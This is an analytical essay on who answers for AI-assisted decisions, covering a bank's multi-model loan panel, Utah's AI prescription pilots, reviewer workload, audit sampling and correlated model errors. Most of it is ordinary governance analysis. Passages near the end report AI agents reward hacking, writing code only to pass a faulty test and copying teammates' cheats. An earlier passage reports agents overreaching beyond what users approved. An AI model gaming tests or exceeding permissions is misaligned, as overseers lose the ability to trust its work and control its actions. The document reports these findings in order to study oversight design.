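The FCA's examples, published on 19 October, cover AI that staff use to support their decisions, which includes a loan panel. Firms remain responsible for the outputs of systems they buy as well as those they build. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the examples create no new requirements. Some findings bear directly on when to name someone. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had introduced AI tools before working out how to govern them. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge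 a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

The committee's question about assurance is still largely unanswered. The examples show a head of lending that oversight mustn't be a box-ticking exercise, but not whether checking fifty panel-assisted loans a month would count as a reasonable step. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings give little indication of what the regulator expects. The FCA could fairly reply that any fixed number would suit some firms badly and soon go out of date. But this flexibility may lead cautious managers to collect paperwork that proves they took steps, whether or not the steps improve any decisions.

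British financial firms still typically seem to leave the decision to a person. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises an October survey by the Bank of England and FCA, which found that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. The firms used them mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The respondents may not represent the whole sector.

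### The governor in HAIA-RECCLIN

The AI Act and the UK regime do little to help an officer whose models disagree. For that situation, Basil Puglisi's *The Haia Recclin Model* proposes a form of the governor role in which a human arbitrates between several AIs.

HAIA stands for "Human Artificial Intelligence Assistant", and RECCLIN for the seven roles that Puglisi gives to the models: researcher, editor, coder, calculator, liaison, ideator and navigator. He assigns the roles according to each model's strengths. In his own work, for example, he used ChatGPT as the main reasoner and Perplexity to check claims.

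Puglisi proposes what he calls the Supreme Court Model for contested questions. Five AIs each give an answer, and if at least three independently agree, their answer becomes a preliminary finding for a human to review. The navigator preserves the minority's view. When two models reached incompatible conclusions in his own work, Puglisi brought in another as a tiebreaker. If the disagreement persists, the human settles it, and the system logs every step.

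Suppose the bank used five models and four recommended the loan. The officer would receive a preliminary finding in favour, with the dissent about the 60% customer attached. This is clearly better than a merged paragraph that leaves the dissent out. The officer can also see from the word "preliminary" that nobody has decided yet.

If one model gathers facts while another does the sums, they haven't answered the same question, so their agreement can't be counted as votes. To count votes, a bank would need a separate round in which all five models received the whole file. The tiebreaker is a bigger worry, since it could settle the most contested point before the loan officer hears of it. Puglisi also compares the human to a final inspector on an assembly line. Inspectors reject faulty goods but don't usually choose what the factory makes, whereas the loan officer has to be able to propose a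 smaller loan that no model suggested.

The proposal is self-published, and the copy on Anthropic's Claude site carries a notice that its content is user-generated and unverified. Puglisi reports that research took 25–40% less time and produced 30% fewer invented claims than with a single AI. These figures come from his own practice and don't test the method. Even if others got the same results, they wouldn't show that the human arbitrates well, because research can get faster while the person at the end approves everything. The document also cites *Nature* research inconsistently, in one place as showing that people working with several AIs outperform single-model approaches, and in another as showing that such teams often do worse than their best individual member.

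The rule about preserving dissent is still worth borrowing, since it costs little and doesn't depend on the performance figures.

### Authority as a matter of degree

Puglisi puts the human in a fixed place at the end of the process. Zeynep Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, doubts that fixed categories such as "human in the loop" describe how people and AI systems share work. Engin's framework uses three scales. *Decision authority* runs continuously from human-led to AI-led decisions, *process autonomy* is how far the system runs without human intervention, and *accountability configuration* is how responsibility is spread among the people and systems involved.

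A system can move along one scale without moving along the others. Engin observes that many financial institutions let AI run fraud detection with considerable autonomy but tightly limit what it may decide.

The bank's panel could change in the same gradual way. At first the models list facts about the firm. Later they recommend an answer, and later still the bank approves small loans automatically unless an officer objects within an hour. The officer's job title might stay the same throughout. Mondaq's *The Mills Review* describes a similar spectrum used by the review, with five levels that run in order from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, according to the human's role. An officer who questions the models and reworks the numbers is roughly a collaborator, while one who signs a finished recommendation is an approver.

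Engin also identifies thresholds at which one kind of oversight stops being enough. Two matter for the loan. The first is when people switch from checking every output to checking samples, and the second is when a system goes from informing decisions to making them. Systems can also move back across a threshold, as when social media platforms brought back human moderators after their automated systems made too many mistakes.

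Authority may well be a matter of degree, but the duty to answer is harder to divide. Hearing that the officer was 40% in charge won't help a refused applicant who asks why. The law also needs a cutoff, and Engin accepts this and presents the framework as a complement to the AI Act's categories.

The scales are most useful for deciding when to revisit an appointment. If an officer who used to read every file now reads one in twenty, they are no longer doing the job they were appointed to do. The bank should then either have the officer read every file again or name someone more senior to answer for a process that is now automated.

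Engin acknowledges that no long-term study of real deployments has validated the framework, and that authority and accountability have no simple physical measure. A bank therefore can't calculate where its panel sits, but it could use the audits from the previous section as a rough guide, since a falling catch rate suggests that authority is moving towards the models.

### Three objections to naming someone

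The oldest of these objections is the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), using the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all contributed, and no single contribution seemed to explain the deaths. Nissenbaum argued that this makes blame harder to assign but doesn't mean nobody deserves it. She also warned that people use the computer itself as a scapegoat.

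Naming the loan officer solves part of this problem. The applicant and the auditor know whom to ask first, and the officer can't blame the software. But the officer can't explain why the judge model left out a dissent, or why IT chose two models that tend to make the same mistakes. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* describes accountability for AI in financial firms as typically scattered among technology, operations, compliance and other departments. Naming one person might make this worse, if everyone in those departments concludes that the decision is now the officer's problem. The bank can prevent that only by also recording what the others answer for.

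We normally hold people responsible for something only if they knew enough about what was happening and had enough control over it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can behave in ways neither their makers nor their operators could have predicted. If such a machine causes harm, perhaps nobody meets those conditions.

This argument is strongest when the machine acts by itself. In the loan case the officer acts, and can refuse a recommendation without knowing how the model produced it, just as people reject advice from colleagues whose minds they can't inspect. So the gap mostly doesn't arise while the AI output remains advice. It can still arise if the officer had no realistic way to spot an error, for instance if all three models repeated a false default rate for the firm's industry from a source that any competent lender would have trusted.

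In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, which is different from accepting blame or punishment for it. An officer who accepts the appointment arguably does this. After the false default rate comes to light, the officer owes the bank an account of what happened and what should change, despite having done nothing wrong. Naming someone can therefore ensure that a person has to explain the harm, but it can't make an innocent person guilty, and a bank that uses the appointment to assign blame is misusing it.

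That misuse is close to what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, investigators faulted the operators, even though a light on their control panel had misled them about whether a crucial valve was closed.

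Naming someone can worsen this problem more easily than the other two. NaviHealth's case managers reportedly risked being fired if nursing-home stays differed too much from the algorithm's estimates. If the company had also named them as accountable for each discharge date, they could have been disciplined for departing from the algorithm and blamed for following it.

The bank can test for this by asking whether a competent officer with the same time, information and powers could have reached a different result. If not, the fault lies with whoever set those conditions. The appointment should say so, and should let the officer hand back a file in writing when there isn't enough time or information to decide it. The manager would then have to decide the file or supply what was missing. If nobody hands back a file during the busiest months of the year, the bank should suspect that officers are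 afraid to use this right.

### Who answers for what in the loan case

The table divides responsibility for the loan by what each person controls. This is a sensible arrangement for the bank and the outside parties involved, but a court might apportion legal liability differently.

| Who | What they control | What they answer for | Who questions them first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Whether this firm gets the loan | Reading the outputs, checking the 60% figure, weighing the dissent and giving reasons | The credit-risk team |
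| Officer's manager | Workload, targets and training | Giving the officer enough time and real freedom to reject outputs | The head of lending |
| The bank, through a named senior manager | The lending policy, the choice of AI systems and whether to use a panel at all | The process as a whole, and putting things right for the applicant | The applicant and the regulator |
| Model providers | How their models work and when they change | What they tell the bank about the models' limits, faults and updates | The bank |
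| Whoever configures the tool that merges outputs | What the tool keeps, shortens or leaves out | Making sure that dissents reach the officer intact | The bank |

The model providers answer for less than an unhappy applicant might expect, because they didn't know the applicant or set the bank's appetite for risk. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA has consistently told firms they cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, vendors or language models. A bank may have a good claim against a provider that hid a known fault, but it still owes the applicant its own explanation.

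The last row of the table needs a person's name, because a tool can't answer for a decision. If the bank's own staff wrote the judge model's instructions, the table should name one of them. If the bank bought a tool with fixed instructions, the supplier answers to the bank for what it promised, and whoever approved the purchase answers for accepting a tool that might leave out a dissent.

Suppose the firm fails six months after the bank approves the loan, because its one large customer left. If the officer saw the dissent and approved the loan without checking how long that customer's contract would last, the officer should answer most of the questions. If the officer checked and found two years remaining, but the customer went bankrupt anyway, the officer can justify the approval even though the loan went bad. But if the merged text left out the dissent and the manager had allowed ten minutes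 per file, the credit-risk team should first question the manager and whoever configured the tool. The officer would still have to explain signing without opening the accounts, and whether handing the file back had been a realistic option.

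## How many decisions one person can answer for

The more AI outputs a loan officer has to read for each case, the fewer cases they can review in a day. Suppose an applicant's file takes 8 minutes to read and each output takes 2. With one model, a case takes 10 minutes, so the officer can review 48 cases in a 480-minute working day. With three models, a case takes 14 minutes and the officer can review 34. With five models, a case takes 18 minutes and the officer can review 26.

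Even these figures are optimistic, because they include no time for breaks or phone calls and no extra time for dealing with a dissent. If the officer needs another 15 minutes to check a dissent in one case out of ten, the average rises to 15.5 minutes per case and the officer can decide 30 cases a day. A panel may well improve each decision, but it reduces the number of decisions one person can make.

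### When the bank assigns forty files

If the bank assigns the officer 40 files a day, reading them takes 560 minutes, but the officer has 480. The officer can read 34 files properly and sign the other 6 unread. Over 220 working days, that comes to 1,320 loans that nobody at the bank really decided.

The officer could instead spend 12 minutes on every file, which looks more conscientious. But the officer would then probably spend two minutes too few on the third output or the firm's accounts. An auditor would also find this harder to detect, because the timestamps would show no file opened for only ten seconds.

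Reviewers can run out of attention as well as time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop looking closely at them. Some give up on approving requests altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The effect may be weaker for a loan officer, who handles fewer and longer cases. But *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending everything to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending less.

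Review becomes a formality when the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). The bank should therefore set a limit in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing down, pausing or adding reviewers when the work exceeds it. The Indian news organisation Scroll has already limited how much AI-assisted output its staff must review because the close checking was tiring them, according to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*.

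### What to do with the other six

The simplest remedy is to add people. The bank is only 80 minutes a day short, so a colleague could take the six extra files. But staffing costs rise in proportion to the number of files, and 400 files a day would need twelve officers.

The bank could also use fewer models on some files. If the officer used three models on 20 files and one model on the other 20, the reading would take 480 minutes. This would be sensible if the bank saved the three-model panel for the larger or more unusual loans.

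The bank can also decide fewer cases by taking in fewer applications or letting them wait. But a queue that grows by six files a day reaches 120 after four working weeks, and a firm that needs money to pay wages may not survive the wait.

Many organisations will prefer to have people review only some kinds of case. Microsoft has argued for sending human reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions of AI agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Choosing those cases is difficult. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that an AI that sorts the material can make the same sort of mistake the review was meant to catch, while a person who sorts it uses up the time the sorting was meant to save. A bank can mostly avoid both problems by sorting on a fact that takes no judgement, such as the size of the loan. If it decides all applications under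 10,000 euros automatically, the loan officer doesn't answer for those decisions, and the bank has to name whoever set the limit as the person who does.

### Reviewing only where the models disagree

When a panel of models reviews the files, it seems natural for the officer to read the ones on which the models disagree. If the three models disagree on 150 of 1,000 files, reading those takes the officer between four and five days, compared with 29 days for all 1,000.

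The officer never sees the other 850. Different models make some of the same mistakes, so they can all be wrong about the same case. If that happens in 2% of the 850, 17 wrong decisions go out unreviewed. Some of these errors may come from missing information rather than the models' abilities. If an applicant's file omits a lawsuit, all three models will probably miss it, and so will any review triggered only by disagreement. Nor would anyone review a firm that all three models recommend refusing, although it may have the most to explain.

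The rule also makes the workload depend on which models the bank buys. If the bank replaces one model with another that behaves much like the remaining two, the models will disagree less often and the officer will have fewer files to read, even if the decisions are no better. The manager may mistake the shorter queue for an improvement, so the bank should have the officer also read a random sample of the files on which the models agree.

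### How large a sample has to be

Checking a random sample of decisions after the fact takes little effort, but the sample must be larger than people tend to expect. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all correct is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1. The auditor must therefore check 299 decisions.

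| Share of decisions that are wrong | Decisions to check for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Working days at 14 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 299 | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 87.4 |

The calculation assumes a random sample from a much larger number of decisions and an auditor who recognises every error. If the auditor misses 30% of the errors, the sample must grow from 299 decisions to 427.

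At 40 files a day, a 10% sample is 20 files a week, so the auditor needs 15 weeks to check 299 files. By then the bank has made 3,000 decisions, of which about 30 were wrong, and the sample has probably included about three of them. Sampling can therefore reveal a fault in the process, but most of the wrong decisions will stand unless the bank finds the cause and reopens similar files.

An average can also hide a fault in a small group. In a Utah trial, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, so a rarely used drug might have received lighter supervision after only a handful of reviews. The state now requires 250 for each group of medications, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A bank should similarly sample small industries separately from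 large ones.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A newer trial in Utah is designed to move from reviewing every case to checking a sample. On 5 October 2026 the New York company Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions there. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the app chooses from eight creams and other topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla's physicians face the same limit on how much they can read, although the app isn't described as a panel.

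The patient numbers below come from HealthDay and from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The last column is an interpretation of what a physician could honestly explain and justify at each stage.

| Patients | What physicians do | What a physician can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it goes out | The treatment each patient receives |
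| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Finding wrong prescriptions quickly and correcting them |
| After the 500th | A physician reviews at least 10% each month, plus every escalation and side effect | The cases reviewed, and acting on any pattern they reveal |

At all three stages, every prescription goes out under the licence of an overseeing physician, whom the state calls the prescriber of record. In the first stage, a patient who asks why they were prescribed a cream can get an answer from someone who considered the case. In the last, up to nine in ten prescriptions may go out without any physician reading them. For those, the overseeing physician can explain the rules the app follows, or read the file and form a new opinion, but can't give reasons for a choice they didn't make. The trial leaves the professional standard of care unchanged (Holland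 & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026), so a physician might have to defend a prescription they never saw.

To advance a stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement between the app and the physicians, and no serious adverse events. The app must also have missed no "hard stops", which are cases it must block or pass to a physician, such as a pregnant patient. A hundred patients is a small number for detecting rare harm. If 1% of prescriptions caused a serious reaction, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first hundred. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Those tests are reassuring about the app's ordinary choices, but less so about how real patients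 use the creams.

Legion Health, which renews existing prescriptions under another Utah trial, has to meet higher targets. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company needs more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Nolla's app chooses the treatment, yet its target is lower, perhaps because two competent dermatologists might pick different creams for the same face and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

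That mildness also makes reviewing after the fact better suited to acne than to lending. A patient can stop using a cream a week later, but a bank can't easily get back 80,000 euros it has lent. Although the bank can reverse a refusal, the firm may have missed its payroll by then.

Utah requires an immediate return to full physician review after a critical system failure or a severe adverse event. This is a good rule, but it requires spare capacity. If the app were issuing 3,000 prescriptions a month, having one physician review each for five minutes would take 250 hours a month, and having two physicians review each would take 500. Unless the company keeps enough physicians available, it will have to stop prescribing or rush the reviews.

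### Answering for the process or for each case

The Doctronic trial had already started a dispute over whether this kind of arrangement is acceptable. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the trial continued. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that such schemes make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

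Others think continuous review has already become a formality. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim calls the idea that people can supervise AI one decision at a time "a comforting fiction". He wants people to set the standards and limits, have other AI systems monitor the work, and take responsibility for the outcome when a system fails. Kazim co-founded an AI governance company, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. His examples are also systems that handle millions of transactions an hour, and a bank that is 80 minutes short is not in that position.

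Palmer makes a more careful case in *The red flag for AI?*, comparing human review of every AI decision to a British law of 1865 that required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of each self-propelled vehicle. He would instead rely on testing before release, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs, because the characteristic danger of AI is that it repeats the same error many times. An officer reading one file at a time might never notice that the panel marks down every restaurant. But Palmer would keep a human involved in the small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, which would probably include many loans.

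One objection to process accountability is that even a well-designed process can leave the affected person with nobody who considered their case. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as reaching an answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from India, where a ration shop using the Aadhaar identity system denied someone food and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility. Process accountability would at least have required naming someone responsible, but it wouldn't have put anyone in the shop with the power to hand over the food.

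*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who approved an AI agent's actions one by one with participants who wrote rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. But the people who approved case by case still let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, and a bank with months to test its rules should do better than they did, so the result is stronger evidence against casual rule-writing than against process accountability in general.

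Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, recommends measuring human reviewers as strictly as the machines, which both sides could accept. If the officer catches most planted errors at ten in the morning but hardly any at five in the afternoon, the bank should set its limit below 34.

For loans as large as 80,000 euros, the bank should keep an officer who reads each file, because the stakes justify the 14 minutes it takes. For very small loans, it can reasonably make the head of lending answer for the process, provided anyone it refuses can have a person decide the case afresh. The bank can't rely on these requests to find its mistakes, because few people will probably ask, just as few appealed in the nursing-home dispute. It still needs staff to handle them. If it automated 400 small-loan decisions a day and 3% of applicants asked for a person, the 12 files would take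 an officer nearly three hours a day.

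## What agreement and disagreement between models show

When three models make the same recommendation on a loan, the strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the models are and whether they tend to be wrong about the same firms. A bank can easily check their accuracy but forget to check for shared mistakes. An officer with 14 minutes for a loan file will be tempted to accept the matching recommendations without looking further.

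### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about juries in 1785. As Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in *Jury Theorems*, it applies when a group settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. It assumes that the voters are competent, meaning each is right more than half the time, and independent, meaning one voter's mistake on a case doesn't make another voter's mistake on it more likely. If both assumptions hold, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

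If three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, because any of the three can be the wrong one. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases. All three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%, so they all agree in 52% of cases, and when they do, they are right 51.2/52.0 = 98.5% of the time.

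Now suppose the three models judge as a single model in half of the cases and independently in the rest, and each is still right 80% of the time. Cases in the shared half where all three are right make up 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the total, and those where all three are wrong make up 0.5 × 20% = 10%. The independent half adds half of each earlier figure.

| Result | Independent models | Models that share half their judgements |
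|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 40% + 25.6% = 65.6% |
| Two right, one wrong | 38.4% | 19.2% |
| One right, two wrong | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10% + 0.4% = 10.4% |
| Majority right | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Unanimous panel right | 51.2/52.0 = 98.5% | 65.6/76.0 = 86.3% |

Statisticians describe this overlap with an error correlation, which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always err together. Here any two models are both wrong in 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% of cases. The correlation is 0.5 because 12% is halfway between the 4% expected from independent models and the 20% expected from models that always err together.

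The models in the overlapping panel agree more often than those in the independent one (76% of cases against 52%), but when they agree, they are about nine times as likely to be wrong. Adding models hardly helps. Even a very large panel would be right only 80% of the time in the shared half of cases, so its majority could be right at most 90% of the time overall. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit under another statistical model of shared errors.

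In a handbook chapter on the same subject, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the claim that larger groups are more reliable, but say the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified premises. They also see a tension between voters' competence and their independence. One interpretation is that whatever makes voters competent, such as reading the same sound evidence, also tends to make them vote alike.

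When the panel splits two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time in both columns (38.4/48.0 and 19.2/24.0). One vote on each side cancels out, leaving the equivalent of a single model's output. An officer who knows only that the vote was two to one in favor has therefore learned no more than from asking one model.

### How often real models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. These chance figures are a little too low as a baseline, since some wrong options are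 more tempting than others and people would choose them more often too.

A loan decision offers only one way to be wrong, so the bank needs to know how often models fail on the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so frequent agreement between them means little. The measure takes the agreement beyond what independence would produce and divides it by the most there could be:

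similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

By this measure, mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

Newer models fit the pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, slightly higher than in the worked example. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

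A standard formula converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters. For *n* models with an average error correlation of *ρ*, that number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula to work on correlated voting by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. The three models in the worked example are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones, and the three that Hossain and colleagues tested are equivalent to about 1.4. This number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. The majority vote of Hossain and colleagues' models scored 93.3% on the first set of pairs, slightly above the models' average, but 68.0% on 300 pairs about safety, below their average of 71%.

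Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. When at least one disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than agreement among nine independent models would be. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the correlation was similar, at 0.44, on a task with more definite answers.

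Forecasting is closer to lending, since both concern what will happen. Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) put 568 settled forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure is probably too high because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. A more useful finding for a bank is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes". If they did the same when asked whether a firm will repay, a vote among them couldn't correct the error.

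Agreement among repeated answers from one model is even weaker evidence than agreement between different models. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. Repeated answers from one model were nearly identical, and a majority vote of three was hardly better than a single answer.

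Some evidence favors panels. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), one model generated 12 candidate answers to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Choosing the most common candidate gave the right answer 36.7% of the time. Choosing the candidate best supported by the answers of separate models, each of which had solved the problem alone, raised this to 56.7%, which included every problem where at least one candidate was right. Wrong answers to such problems vary widely, so several models rarely give the same one. On ten-option multiple-choice questions, though, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time.

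When models can only answer yes or no, all the wrong ones give the same answer. The officer will learn more by asking each model for something specific, such as the firm's cash left over after loan repayments, because wrong figures are likely to differ. Three matching figures are therefore better evidence that the sum is correct than three matching yeses are that the loan is good, unless the models all copied the figure from the same wrong page.

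### Why they share mistakes

Researchers have suggested plausible causes for the errors that models share, but haven't cleanly separated them. Spiro points first to training data, because all the large models learn from much of the same public internet. A false claim that many websites repeat can reach every model on the panel. Developers also use similar training methods, rewarding answers that people rate as helpful, which could make the models overconfident in similar ways. There is little evidence for this second cause. When Hossain and colleagues applied one such method to three small models, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

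Some models are also built from others. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one derived from the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although neither company had publicly stated a connection. Developers also increasingly train models on other models' outputs, and the new model may learn the old one's mistakes.

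Buying models from three companies is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues got more independence by mixing strong models with small open ones, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three strong models from different companies.

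Shared sources are the cause a bank can do most about. If the bank gives all three models the same market report, an error in the report reaches all three. The bank could instead have each model research the industry separately and list its sources, so that the officer can see whether they all relied on one page. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives some reason to think varied inputs help. Its three classifiers of speakers at council meetings used the same underlying model but received different examples and context. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier.

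### Agreement after the models have seen each other's answers

Some tools let models read one another's answers and revise their own. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between models that answered separately, because a later answer may simply repeat an earlier one. In *POIROT* (2026), AI agents voted on which of them had caused a failure. After the agents read each other's self-assessments, the share of cases with a unanimous vote rose from 0–39% to 30–79%, but accuracy often fell, by 49 percentage points in two tests.

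In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

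Marking the cheat as rejected gave limited protection against copying. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The copying would be hard to spot by comparing texts, because every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote its own code. Similarly, three reports that a bank receives may share one origin even if they are worded differently.

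Not every model copied the cheating it saw. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Honest warnings also reduced copying in one experiment, where a cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

Vaid's experiments don't show how often a model will give up a correct fact. The agents gained something by copying, because cheating was the only way to pass the faulty test. A model that reads another's view of a loan has no such test to pass. Breaking a rule is also different from getting a fact wrong, since an agent may cheat even when its knowledge of programming is sound.

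In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether four fairly small open models would give up correct factual answers. Each model first answered a question alone, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. If it was right, it then read three scripted answers that all gave the same wrong answer. Depending on the model, it switched to the wrong answer between 8% and 90% of the time. One model's rate rose from 8% to 89% when its own first answer was hidden. In several of the models that had switched, Ni and Zou also found internal signs that the model still represented the unstated fact behind its first answer (Spain, in this example). A switch is therefore poor evidence that a model has found a mistake.

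More capable models may be less likely to follow the crowd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend unfamiliar songs after seeing how many recommendations each song already had. All 13 models they tested favored songs that already had more recommendations, but the more capable models did so less. Choosing songs is very different from assessing credit risk, so the result may not carry over.

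Discussion between models can reveal an unnoticed error. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes early work in which debate made answers more factual, and later work that found debate no more accurate than separate answers when both used the same method to combine answers. The bank can get most of the benefit of discussion by saving each model's independent answer before letting the models criticise each other. The officer should count agreement only among the saved answers and read the criticism for new facts.

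### Majority, unanimity, track record or judge

A bank with three saved answers needs a rule for combining them, even if only to decide which files the officer should examine most closely. The figures below use the panel that shares half its judgements and assume each model correctly judges 80% of good loans and 80% of bad ones.

| Rule for recommending approval | Bad loans approved | Good loans refused |
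|---|---|---|
| Follow one model | 20% | 20% |
| At least two of three say yes | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| All three say yes | 10.4% | 34.4% |

Requiring every model to approve a loan prevents 4.8 more of every 100 bad loans than requiring a majority, but turns away 19.2 more of every 100 good ones. If good and bad applicants are equally common, unanimity is more profitable than a majority only when a bad loan costs the bank more than four times what a good one earns. If good applicants outnumber bad ones nine to one, a bad loan has to cost more than 36 times what a good one earns. A manager who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect unanimity to let through only 0.8% of bad loans, but the actual share is thirteen times that.

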